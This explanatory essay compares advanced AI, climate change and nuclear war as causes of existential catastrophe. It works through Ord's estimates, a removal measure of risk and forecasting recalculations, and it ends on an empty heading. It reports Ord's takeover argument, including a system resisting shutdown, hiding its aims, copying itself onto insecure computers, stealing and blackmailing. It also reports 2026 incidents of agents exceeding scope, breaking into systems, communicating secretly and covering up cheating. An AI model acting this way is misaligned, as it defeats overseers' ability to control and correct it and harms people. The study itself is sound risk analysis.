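# Whether advanced AI, climate change or nuclear war matters most for humanity's long-run future

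## What is compared, and what it means for one cause to outweigh another

Researchers in philosophy, risk analysis and forecasting study events that could end human history early or set its direction for thousands or even billions of years. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), climate change and nuclear war are three possible causes of such an event, and writers disagree about which is most important. Some of the disagreement concerns facts, such as how much soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere, or how soon machines could do scientific research. The rest arises because writers measure importance in different ways.

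Advanced AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, including research. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord places AI among the emerging dangers that may threaten humanity far more this century than climate change or nuclear war. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI that can do the research people do could make this the most important century in history.

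Climate change is the warming of the planet by greenhouse gases from human activity. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of the field, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) lists worse droughts, floods, heatwaves and famines among the expected effects of greater warming, and says academics still debate whether these could bring down civilisation. He cites Kemp and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that scientists have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". Ord acknowledged in a podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *#72*, 2020) that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge rate the danger well above his own estimate.

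The argument that nuclear war matters most is the oldest of the three. *The Precipice* recounts that twentieth-century philosophers discussed humanity's power to destroy itself as a question of "nuclear ethics", because the nuclear danger dominated all others. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the former US war planner Daniel Ellsberg were among those who warned that an all-out nuclear exchange could destroy civilisation. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the number of warheads at about 12,500 in 2023, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s. The gravest projections concern nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would cool the planet.

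Engineered pandemics are a fourth danger, which Ord rates close to AI. They matter to this comparison mainly because AI, climate stress and war may each change how likely such a pandemic is.

### Catastrophes, trajectories and lock-in

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity but from which recovery is possible, such as a nuclear war that kills two billion people and whose survivors rebuild over a few centuries. Proposed lower thresholds vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets the threshold at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at the death of a tenth of the world's population, the share that a large forecasting tournament in 2022 also used. Covid-19 falls between the two. *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord's later update of his book, puts its death toll at more than 25 million, while a tenth of humanity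 is roughly 800 million people.

If the same war left its survivors at subsistence level on a damaged planet, and no advanced civilisation ever arose again, the loss would be permanent even though humanity survived. Such a collapse is an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, meaning the range of good futures still within reach. Ord adds a third kind, unrecoverable dystopia, which he described in an interview with Andy Fitch as "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime takes global power and nobody can ever get free of it.

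Extinction alone is too simple a measure, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe runs down, so the definition has to concern premature extinction. It also cannot depend on the survival of *Homo sapiens*, since our descendants might evolve into another species and flourish. Greaves therefore tries "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". That definition still leaves out much of what people fear from each of the three causes, including permanent tyranny, permanent collapse after a nuclear war, and warming so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people for as long as humanity lasts.

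Greaves allows that, from an impartial point of view, machines could replace humanity without catastrophe if they were capable of well-being or created beings who were. The plainer definition above counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe whatever follows it. This difference matters for AI in particular, because someone who accepts Greaves's point will put AI's existential risk somewhat lower than someone who does not, even if they agree on every forecast.

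Permanence is also a difficult criterion because nobody can observe it at the time. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian takeover, carried out with AI, that looks certain to last. It could still collapse, and then it would never have been an existential catastrophe if the term requires an actual loss of most future value. She leans towards a definition based on expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Under that definition, a takeover with a 90% chance of lasting forever counts as an existential catastrophe on the day it happens. Researchers use these terms loosely. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers only scenarios that bear on extinction and treats "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as interchangeable, so a probability from his review covers fewer outcomes than one from Ord.

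Ethical views differ on how bad extinction would be. On a totalist view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, early extinction would remove nearly all of the total. Greaves notes that the answer is less clear on "person-affecting" views, on which (roughly) an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering. People who hold such views may still regard a permanent tyranny as an immense disaster. They will rank the three causes by how readily each could produce a dystopia and pay less attention to the odds of extinction.

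Trajectory is the kind of future humanity gets if it survives, including who holds power and which values prevail. Two futures without any catastrophe can have different trajectories even if billions of people live long lives in both. For example, many countries might go on arguing about how to live, or a single government might provide comfort for all and permit no new ideas. If humanity achieved a third less under that government than it could have, the loss would be enormous, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe, which has to destroy most of what humanity could achieve.

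Lock-in means that a society's key features are fixed indefinitely, possibly for billions of years. A dictatorship that could enforce its own succession and suppress every rival forever would be a case of lock-in, whereas one that dies with its founder changes society's trajectory for only a few decades. The term also covers good outcomes, such as a permanent and effective ban on slavery. Ord refers only to bad lock-in when he writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

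The definition of advanced AI excludes systems that excel at only one thing. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins. Ord credits it with structures for 200 million of them, against about 50 thousand that biologists had determined before, but it cannot do a researcher's job. Ord told Fitch about a 2016 survey that used a stricter standard than "most intellectual work". It asked machine-learning researchers when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which includes manual labour and allows no exceptions.

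### Frequent catastrophes and final ones

A cause can be the likeliest to kill a billion people and not the likeliest to end the human story. A formula in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the relation between the two explicit:

P(E) = p × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

P(E) is the probability of an existential outcome, and p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, C. Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome, given that C occurs. The last term covers existential outcomes that occur without C, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control to machines.

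An example with invented numbers shows how one cause can rank higher on catastrophic risk and another on existential risk. Suppose nuclear war has a 10% chance of causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe this century, humanity has a 2% chance of never recovering from it, and nuclear war can lead to an existential outcome in no other way. Its existential risk is 10% × 2%, or 0.2%. Suppose AI has only a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe, but with a 20% chance that humanity never recovers, and a further 1% chance of permanently taking control from people without mass death. Its existential risk is 2% × 20% + 1%, or 1.4%. Nuclear war is then five times as likely as AI to cause the catastrophe, but AI is seven times as likely to cause an existential outcome. Much of the argument over the three causes is about the chance that humanity never recovers from a catastrophe and the chance of a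 permanent loss without one, and history offers very little evidence about either.

Q can also mislead, because it can change while existential risk stays the same. Suppose civilisation-scale catastrophes have a total probability of 10%, with 8 percentage points from milder ones, from which humanity always recovers, and 2 from severe ones, from which it recovers half the time. Q is then 90%, and the existential risk is 1%. If diplomats prevent three-quarters of the milder catastrophes, the total probability falls to 4% and Q falls to 75%. Recovery now looks less likely, but the existential risk is still 1% and fewer people will die.

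### Three measures of a cause's weight

Direct risk is the probability that a cause itself brings about an existential catastrophe within some period, usually the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three proposed routes from AI to global catastrophe. First, people might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI might contribute to military escalation. Second, AI might advance other sciences, such as biology, faster than anyone can govern them. Third, people might lose control of a system with superhuman planning ability. Only the third route clearly belongs to AI's direct risk, because the other two lead to catastrophe through wars and pathogens. Two people who agree on how likely each route is can therefore give very different numbers for AI if one counts all three and the other counts only loss of control.

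The removal measure credits a cause with all its indirect effects as well. For a cause X,

D(X) = total risk − total risk if X were absent.

Total risk is the probability that at least one existential catastrophe occurs, from any source. D(X) is positive if the world would be safer without X and negative if it would be more dangerous. Like direct risk, it is measured in percentage points.

Influence on trajectory is the spread in value between the futures that X selects among if humanity survives. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 100. If the course of climate change decides whether a surviving future is worth 80 or 85, and the way people build advanced AI decides whether it is worth 55 or 90, the spreads are 5 and 35. None of these futures loses most of humanity's potential, so both causes could have a direct risk of zero and a removal measure of zero,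 and AI would still matter seven times as much as climate change by this measure.

The spread in value between futures can be compared with extinction risk on one scale, with some care. Averting one percentage point of extinction risk, in a world heading for a future worth 80, gains 0.8 units of expected value. Moving from the future worth 55 to the one worth 90 gains 35 units, as much as averting about 44 points of extinction risk. But the spread doesn't include the probability that people can bring about the better future. If they had only a one-in-fifty chance of changing the outcome from the worse future to the better one, the expected gain would be 0.7 units, slightly less than from averting one point of extinction risk.

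Ord accepted this sort of partial accounting when Wiblin and colleagues pressed him on extreme warming. Koehler suggested that a planet with far less habitable land might lower humanity's chances of settling beyond the Earth. Ord doubted that the effect would be large and thought that only a very extreme event could produce it. He agreed, though, that if the loss of land cut humanity's potential in half, it would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe. On that reasoning, an analyst who counts only losses of most of humanity's potential leaves out losses that fall just short of that threshold.

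### Risk factors and the example of great-power war

The removal measure comes from Ord. Analysts usually divide existential risk into what he calls silos, such as asteroids, pandemics, climate change and AI, and estimate each separately. Some conditions fit into no silo because they raise the probability of existential catastrophe by making several other dangers worse. Ord calls these risk factors. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, defines a security factor as anything that lowers that probability. Ord's example is better education.

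Ord's main example of a risk factor is great-power war, meaning war between any of the world's most powerful countries or blocs. Such a war need not threaten humanity's survival by itself, but *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that it could add to the danger by pushing the countries involved towards using weapons of mass destruction, or by drawing money into inventing worse ones. As a precedent, Ord pointed out to Fitch that scientists built the atomic bomb during a great-power war, and that great-power friction then drove the nuclear build-up of the Cold War.

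Ord measures the factor by imagining a button that guarantees no great-power war for the next hundred years. He judges that pressing it would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total at one in six, so the button would remove about 1.7 percentage points. That is more than the risk he attributes to all natural dangers combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. Yet he remarked that effective altruists tend to treat someone who works on asteroids as a colleague in existential risk and someone who works on US-China relations as an outsider.

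The tenth is a considered guess, and Ord describes no model behind it. He writes that his estimates in general should "show the right order of magnitude", a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces. *Great power conflict*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe "directly due to war" in the next century between 0.05% and 2%. Ord's 1.7 percentage points lie inside that range, but the comparison needs the same caution, because the top of the range is forty times the bottom and the two figures measure different things. Ord's includes the harm that rivalry does to the handling of AI and pandemics even if no war breaks out.

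How much a risk factor matters depends heavily on the size of the hazards it acts on, so slightly raising a large risk can matter far more than multiplying a small one. Ord's conversation with Wiblin and colleagues provides the basis for a calculation. Suppose extreme climate change has a one-in-twenty chance of happening and would multiply the existential risk from natural pandemics by ten. Ord puts that risk at about one in 10,000, so the factor adds 5% × 9 × 0.01%, or less than a two-hundredth of a percentage point. Now suppose the ordinary strain of a warming world raises the risk from AI by a tenth, to the one-in-ten chance that Ord gives it. Without the strain, that risk would be about 9.1%, so the strain adds roughly 0.9 percentage points, about two hundred times as much. Ord offers the one-tenth increase as a sketch and says he would welcome someone working out the interactions properly.

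### Why the shares do not add up to 100%

Suppose two hazards, A and B, each have a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, independently of each other. A factor F harms nobody directly but doubles each of these chances, which would be 0.5% without it. The chance that at least one hazard causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, slightly less than 2% because there is a 0.01% chance that both do.

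| World | Total risk | D: fall in total risk | D as a share of 1.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and F all present | 1.99% | | |
| Without A | 1.00% | 0.99 points | 49.7% |
| Without B | 1.00% | 0.99 points | 49.7% |
| Without F | 0.9975% | 0.9925 points | 49.9% |

The three shares sum to about 149% because half of A's risk exists only because of F, and the removal measure counts that half under both A and F. Similarly, if a crash needed both an icy road and a drunk driver, removing either would have prevented it, so each is fully responsible by this test.

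Ord uses his buttons to make the point to Wiblin and colleagues that once someone has pressed one, the next no longer has the effect it would have had if pressed first. In the example, removing F first lowers total risk by 0.9925 percentage points, to 0.9975%. Removing A next lowers it by 0.4975 points, to 0.5%, and removing B eliminates the rest. These reductions do sum to 1.99 points. But if A and B are removed first, F has no risk left to double, so removing it achieves nothing. F's contribution therefore ranges from zero to about half of the total, depending on when it is removed. Ord's convention is to measure each cause as though nobody had pressed any other button.

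Shares of responsibility can add up to more than 100%, because the same catastrophe may need more than one cause. If AI accounts for 60% of existential risk, for example, nuclear war could still account for more than 40%. Showing that one cause outweighs another by the removal measure therefore requires a separate estimate for each.

### Two consequences for factors

Suppose that factor F raises the probability of hazard A from a₀ to a and affects no other hazard. Let r be the combined probability of all the other hazards. Removing A lowers total risk by a(1 − r). Removing F lowers it by (a − a₀)(1 − r), which is smaller unless a₀ is zero. A factor that raises only one hazard therefore cannot outweigh that hazard, and can equal it only if the hazard could not exist without the factor. With the numbers above, if F had doubled the probability of A, removing F would lower total risk by 0.495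 points, compared with 0.99 for removing A.

By the removal measure, climate change could not outweigh nuclear war if the whole case for it were that droughts and migration make nuclear war more likely, however strong the link. The same holds for AI if its only effect were to make nuclear war more likely. Anyone who ranks either above nuclear war has to show that it acts on several hazards at once or carries a substantial direct risk, or else argue from trajectory instead. Great-power war meets the first condition because it affects the risks from nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI.

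A factor that lowers a hazard has no such ceiling, because its effect is the risk it prevents, which can exceed the risk that remains. Suppose a safeguard S keeps the risk from hazard A at a, and that without S it would be a′. Removing S raises total risk by (a′ − a)(1 − r), while removing A lowers it by a(1 − r), so S has the larger effect whenever a′ is more than twice a. For example, if A is at 1% and would be at 3% without S, and B is at 1%, removing S adds 1.98 percentage points to total risk and removing A subtracts 0.99.

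AI could outweigh nuclear war by making it rarer. If AI helped governments verify treaties or recognise false alarms, and the risk from nuclear war would otherwise be more than twice as high, that reduction alone would be larger than the risk nuclear war still contributes. The effect would have the opposite sign to the one people usually have in mind, because AI would be lowering total risk. By the removal measure, "AI matters more than nuclear war" can therefore be true either because AI adds more risk than nuclear war does or because it prevents more than nuclear war adds. A cause that both adds and prevents risk may get a small D because these effects cancel, even if it has changed the world more than anything else.

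### What would be absent from a world without AI

Using the removal measure requires describing the world without the cause. This is easy for nuclear war, because the world has gone without one since 1945, and another century without one requires no change in farming, medicine, industry or science. The description must also specify whether leaders still fear war. If they know war will not come, they stop building weapons against it, but if they still fear it, the arms race continues. Ord, writing about great-power war, expects "less building of weapons" in his safer world, so he must be assuming that the fear of war is removed too.

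A world without climate change needs a little more specifying. Ord imagines the next century with everything else in place and the climate no longer a problem, so that people now fighting climate change could do other work and governments would have one less thing to disagree about. The comparison is not with a history without fossil fuels, which would also lack most of industrial civilisation. Ord's scenario is artificial, but most people discussing a world without climate change would picture roughly the same thing.

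"A world without AI" has no such agreed picture. It might be a world in which nobody ever builds advanced AI but today's systems remain, or one with no machine learning at all, and so without AlphaFold's protein structures or any vaccines and pathogens that may follow from them. It might also be a world in which advanced AI arrives and does what its makers intend. Ord's figure of one in ten is for "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals diverge from ours, so the natural counterfactual is aligned AI rather than no AI. But aligned AI would still leave other dangers. A tyrant could own it, and Ord suggested to Fitch that AI might become a risk factor by putting great numbers of people out of work, which could unsettle international relations and give rise to new extreme ideologies.

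The choice among these versions can change the answer a good deal, even when AI's direct risk stays the same. Suppose advanced AI carries a direct risk of 5% but has cut all other existential risk from 4% to 2% through better medicine and forecasting. Total risk is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. Compared with a world without advanced AI, where total risk would be 4%, D is 2.9 points. Compared with a world where AI is safe and just as helpful, where total risk would be 2%, D is 4.9 points. If AI had instead cut the other risks from 8% to 2%, D against the world without advanced AI would be −1.1 points, meaning that AI lowers total risk despite its 5% direct risk.

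The comparison also depends on the period it covers. A ban that delayed advanced AI until after 2100 would count as eliminating the danger from AI in any estimate that covers only this century, even if the danger returned in full in the next. Over a longer period, the value of the delay would depend on what people did with the extra decades.

Comparing influence on humanity's trajectory avoids part of this problem, because it does not require imagining a world without AI. The futures being compared all contain advanced AI and differ in who controls it and for what purposes. The comparison does require judging how much better one such future is than another, and people with different values may never agree on that.

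## The ordering of risks in Ord's The Precipice

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord ranks dangers by their direct risk over the next hundred years, until about 2120. Aird (2020) entered all of Ord's figures in a public database of existential risk estimates.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
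| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **1 in 6** |
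| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

On these figures, AI is a hundred times as likely as climate change or nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord excludes "naturally" arising pandemics from the total for natural risks because air travel and other features of modern life have changed how diseases arise and spread. The row for other anthropogenic risks covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

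Humanity keeps its potential only if it avoids every catastrophe in the table. If the risks are independent, the chance of that is the product of the chances of avoiding each one:

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.82

The first four factors are for AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other anthropogenic risks. The cubed factor covers nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and the squared factor covers "naturally" arising pandemics and total natural risk. Total risk comes to about 18%, or 1 in 5.6, close to Ord's rounded 1 in 6.

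Almost all of this comes from the first four factors, which give 17.6% by themselves. Removing the risk from AI would lower the total to 8.7%, while removing both climate change and nuclear war as direct causes would lower it by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### What kind of numbers these are

The figures are Ord's best guesses. He rounds most of them to the nearest factor of ten and warns in the table's caption that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

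Ord also assumes in his estimates that people will recognise these dangers and work seriously to reduce them. Without that effort, he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high, or 1 in 3. His figure for AI therefore already allows for some success in making AI safe. A small figure elsewhere in the table may likewise depend on work that people have yet to do, so it is not a reason to stop that work.

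Nobody can check these figures the way they could check a weather forecaster's, by seeing whether it rains on one in six of the days given a one-in-six chance. The statistician Steven Stern distinguishes calibration (whether the probabilities themselves are right) from discrimination (whether more likely events rank higher). Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, finds no basis for thinking Ord's values are well calibrated and reads them as a ranking. He also disagrees with the ranking, because he finds rogue AI less concerning than climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

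Stern's example of asteroids shows how far estimates can diverge even where there is a physical record. Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the moon to put the chance of an extinction-level strike in the next century at 1 in 300 million. Ord's estimate is 1 in a million, which is 300 times higher. Some of that difference may come from what each man counts, but Ord's estimates for AI and climate change differ by a factor of only 100.

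Some critics reject the numbers for AI altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its two authors reposted in 2026, argues that no validated model or method supports these numbers. The authors support quantitative forecasting in general, but they think governments should not base costly policies on guesses expressed as numbers. If they are right, the order of the three causes is unknown. That would not justify putting climate change or nuclear war first, because nobody has a validated method for estimating the chance of a permanent collapse after a nuclear war either.

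Forecasters can partly address the problem by predicting smaller losses that people would live to observe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. A good record on the smaller disasters would lend some support to the forecasts of larger ones, but it would give little evidence about whether a loss would be permanent.

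### The argument for one in ten

In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord reaches his 10% figure for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity would then fail to stay in charge of its future. For nuclear war, he multiplies a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that it would end human potential, which makes 0.1%. The AI figure is a hundred times higher because Ord thinks the arrival of superhuman AI is ten times as likely as a full-scale nuclear war, and ten times as likely to end human potential if it happens.

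Ord sets out his reasoning, which has four premises, in a part of the book that the magazine Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020).

The first is that AI will surpass human abilities in almost every domain this century. Ord relies mainly on a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. His estimate is more cautious because he gives the same 50% chance for the period to about 2120.

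The next problem is alignment, which means giving an AI system goals that match human values. In 2020 a leading approach to advanced AI combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards for some actions or outcomes and learns to earn more of them. Human values are too complex to write down as a rule for giving rewards, and researchers cannot yet infer them fully from behaviour. People also hold different values and change their minds. Some developers may not even try to align their systems, because they want to win wars or maximise profits.

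Ord argues that a capable system with a flawed rule would be dangerous because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after being switched off. The system would resist being shut down because it was pursuing reward, even if it felt no fear or resentment. Since people would interfere if they noticed, it would do best to hide what it was doing until they could no longer stop it.

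Ord's third premise is that such a system could take control. It would not need robots, since Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan rose to power by persuading people to fight for them. As a lower bound, he describes one possible route in which the system hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, and steals money from their owners' bank accounts. It then pays, blackmails or persuades people to work for it, which gives it the power of a large criminal organisation and makes it much harder to destroy. It might then improve its own intelligence, invent weapons, manipulate world leaders, or have its human followers use weapons of mass destruction.

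Ord gives the least space to the last premise, that the loss would be permanent. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own future because of their mental abilities, and a more intelligent system would have the same advantage over humans. It would also have reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, so people could not correct the mistake later. For this to be an existential catastrophe, the resulting future must also be far worse than what humanity could have achieved. Ord thinks even a sincere attempt at alignment could leave humanity with a shallow or powerless existence.

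Ord's 20% is the combined probability of everything after the first premise. It is roughly what three steps would give if each had a 58% chance, given the ones before. If each step instead had a 20% chance, the combined probability would be 0.8%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of superhuman AI gives a total risk of 0.4%, which is still four times Ord's figure for climate change or nuclear war. At 10% for each step, the total is 0.05%, which is lower than his figure for either.

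*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches a similar figure by assigning a probability to each of six premises, the last being that disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. The estimate was about 5% by 2070 when the report became public in 2021, and the author raised it to more than 10% a year later. The agreement with Ord is weak confirmation, because people who make these estimates read each other's work and talk to one another. Aird warns that the entries in his database are unlikely to be very independent.

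A common objection to the third premise is that intelligence is not the same as power. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a September 2026 commentary, a professor makes this objection using the standard example of a system that sets out to turn the planet into paperclips. He points out that it would need planning permission for its factories, and that protesters and courts would stand in its way. This is a good objection if the system acts openly. But the system Ord describes would act without permission, and human criminals already commit the kinds of thefts and break-ins it would use. The two sides therefore disagree chiefly about how long a system could keep its activities secret, and whether people could still stop it once they found out.

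### Ord's later reviews

In a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed how four of the dangers in his table had changed. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones to about a factor of ten and none had moved that far.

The climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were on a lower path than people had feared, in part because governments and others had acted. Scientists had also narrowed the estimated range of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and found extreme values less likely, which meant the world was already safer than they had thought. When Ord published the talk on the EA Forum, a reader pointed out that the latest international assessment also projects severe impacts at lower temperatures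 than before. Ord appears to have replied, conceding that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate too.

On nuclear war, Ord cited the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for disarmament work. On pandemics, he wrote that Covid-19 had shown that countries unite against a common threat for only a few months, but that scientists had developed several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. He also expected language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, to help more people learn how to make dangerous pathogens unless developers removed that ability.

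His view of AI had changed mostly in its reasoning. The scenario in the book concerned agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, and language models were not inherently agents. They had also been trained on an enormous amount of text about human values, so the challenge was now to make them "care" about ethics rather than to inform them about it. And because they learn from human writing, Ord thought their progress might level off near the human range. However, he thought the race among the largest technology companies would push developers into riskier releases. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, which he counted as a gain.

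Some of that reassurance did not last. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025), Ord discussed how reinforcement learning had since made language models seek goals and even behave deceptively. This brings them closer to the agents in his original argument, though they still start from human text, unlike AlphaZero and the other game-playing systems he had in mind in 2020.

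### Evidence from agents at work

In 2026 the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents under test had exceeded their authorised scope and broken into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated secretly through message boards, violated instructions and covered up cheating, according to *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal by two writers who have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe.

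The two authors see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and regard the conduct as learned tactics. But Ord's second premise doesn't require volition. He wrote in 2020 that deception would follow from the pursuit of reward, without any emotion or urge to survive. The premise requires that training often fails to produce systems that stay within the limits people set, and that some of the systems that exceed those limits hide it. The incidents are direct evidence for both claims.

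They are much weaker evidence that AI could take control for good. Breaking into other people's computers is one of the steps on Ord's route, and in 2020 he wrote that no system could do any of those steps. But people discovered the break-ins and stopped the agents. Broad and Metz note in *AI could possibly end humanity* (September 2026) that companies can currently switch off a system that misbehaves, though some experts worry that future systems will resist. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told them "We are very far away" and said he would worry much more about an escaped virus.

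Opinion inside the industry has moved in the other direction. Ord wrote in 2020 that even those who urged caution agreed that advanced AI was decades away. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

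### Doubts about the estimates

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a detailed commentary on the table, Aird is unsure what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes, which is the scenario Ord discusses most. It might also include systems that try to obey but make a catastrophic mistake, systems that faithfully serve a tyrant, and systems that pursue what people mistakenly believe they value. Or it could extend to systems that cause disaster as a by-product, for example by upsetting nuclear strategies. Ord also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines, but Aird can't tell whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it doesn't, the total direct risk from AI is higher than the table shows.

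Aird also doubts that resource shortages and loss of species are as dangerous as nuclear war, and he notes how high Ord rates unforeseen and other anthropogenic risks, at 33 and 20 times the risk from nuclear war. Even without the AI figure, climate change and nuclear war would therefore be well down Ord's list.

Aird's database contains a few estimates that would put AI last or nuclear war first. In a critical review of *The Precipice*, James Fodor puts the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over the century, half of Ord's figure for climate change. Fodor considers only one route to catastrophe and says nobody should take his numbers very seriously. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has disputed some of his inputs and offered much higher ones.

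A 2018 model by Dave Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, implies that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-run potential by about 0.29% a year in expectation. If that rate held for a century, the loss would come to about 25%, well above Ord's 10% for AI. Denkenberger based the effects of such a war on a survey sent to 31 researchers, seven of whom replied, including himself. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051% a year, or about 5% over a century.

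### A recalculation from forecasts

Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, calculated the figures in steps that others can check. He took forecasts from Metaculus, a public prediction website, for the chance that each cause would kill at least 10% or 95% of humanity this century. He then multiplied them by the chance that the survivors would die out, which he based mainly on guesses by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez.

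| Cause, 21st century | 10–95% of people die | Over 95% die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.40% | 7.20% | 2.84% |
| Nuclear war | 9.22% | 0.384% | 0.299% |
| Synthetic biology | 8.74% | 0.864% | 0.220% |
| Climate change and geoengineering | 1.58% | 0.016% | 0.011% |

The forecasters give AI and nuclear war the same 9.6% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity. But they think three-quarters of such AI catastrophes would kill more than 95% of people, compared with one in twenty-five such nuclear wars. That puts the chance of AI killing more than 95% of people at 7.20%. Grilo gives the survivors roughly a 39% chance of dying out, so the chance of both is about 2.8%, nearly the whole of the AI figure.

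AI still comes first, but its risk is only nine or ten times that of nuclear war, compared with a hundred times in Ord's estimates. Its risk is nearly 270 times that of climate change, a larger gap than Ord's. Part of the nuclear figure is an artefact of how Grilo treats futures in which less than a tenth of humanity dies. He assigns all of them some chance of extinction, including those with no nuclear war at all. Without this component, the nuclear figure falls by about a sixth and the order stays the same.

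More seriously, the forecasts imply a 4.16% chance that all causes together kill more than 95% of people, which is less than the 7.20% for AI alone. Grilo points this out and reports that several experienced forecasters had misgivings about relying on Metaculus. His figures also cover only extinction, so they leave out a permanent loss of human control without mass death, and any collapse that people survive but never recover from.

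In a later comment on Ord's talk, the same analyst put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year, less than a millionth of what his earlier figure implies. He relied heavily on the record of past wars, in which very large death tolls are rare. Another reader objected that such a low number leaves almost no room for the model to be wrong, since giving 1% weight to a model that put the risk at 5 in a million per year would raise the estimate more than eight thousand times. Grilo answered that a model's predictions should affect how much weight it gets, and that the historical record is evidence against high ones. A lower figure for nuclear war would only strengthen AI's place at the top of the ordering.

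### Whether Ord exaggerates

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays that existential risk is substantially lower than many leading effective altruists believe. His first case is Ord's treatment of climate change. A later essay, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)* (Thorstad 2023), addresses Ord's argument that cheaper biotechnology greatly increases the number of people who could cause a worldwide catastrophe, and so the chance that one of them wants to.

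Other writers support Ord on climate change. Grilo quotes John Halstead, who wrote a long report on the subject and struggles to get the direct extinction risk above 1 in 100,000. One reply is that extinction is too narrow a test, since survivors of a collapse might never industrialise again, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily mined coal.

If Thorstad is right about climate change and pandemics, Ord's estimate of total risk is too high, but the gap between AI and climate change is even wider than Ord thinks. Thorstad's criticism could change which of the three causes ranks first only if it applied much more strongly to AI. Thorstad accepts that even a 1% chance of extinction this century would be frightening. A 1% risk from AI would still be ten times Ord's estimate for either climate change or nuclear war.

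### How wrong the figures would have to be

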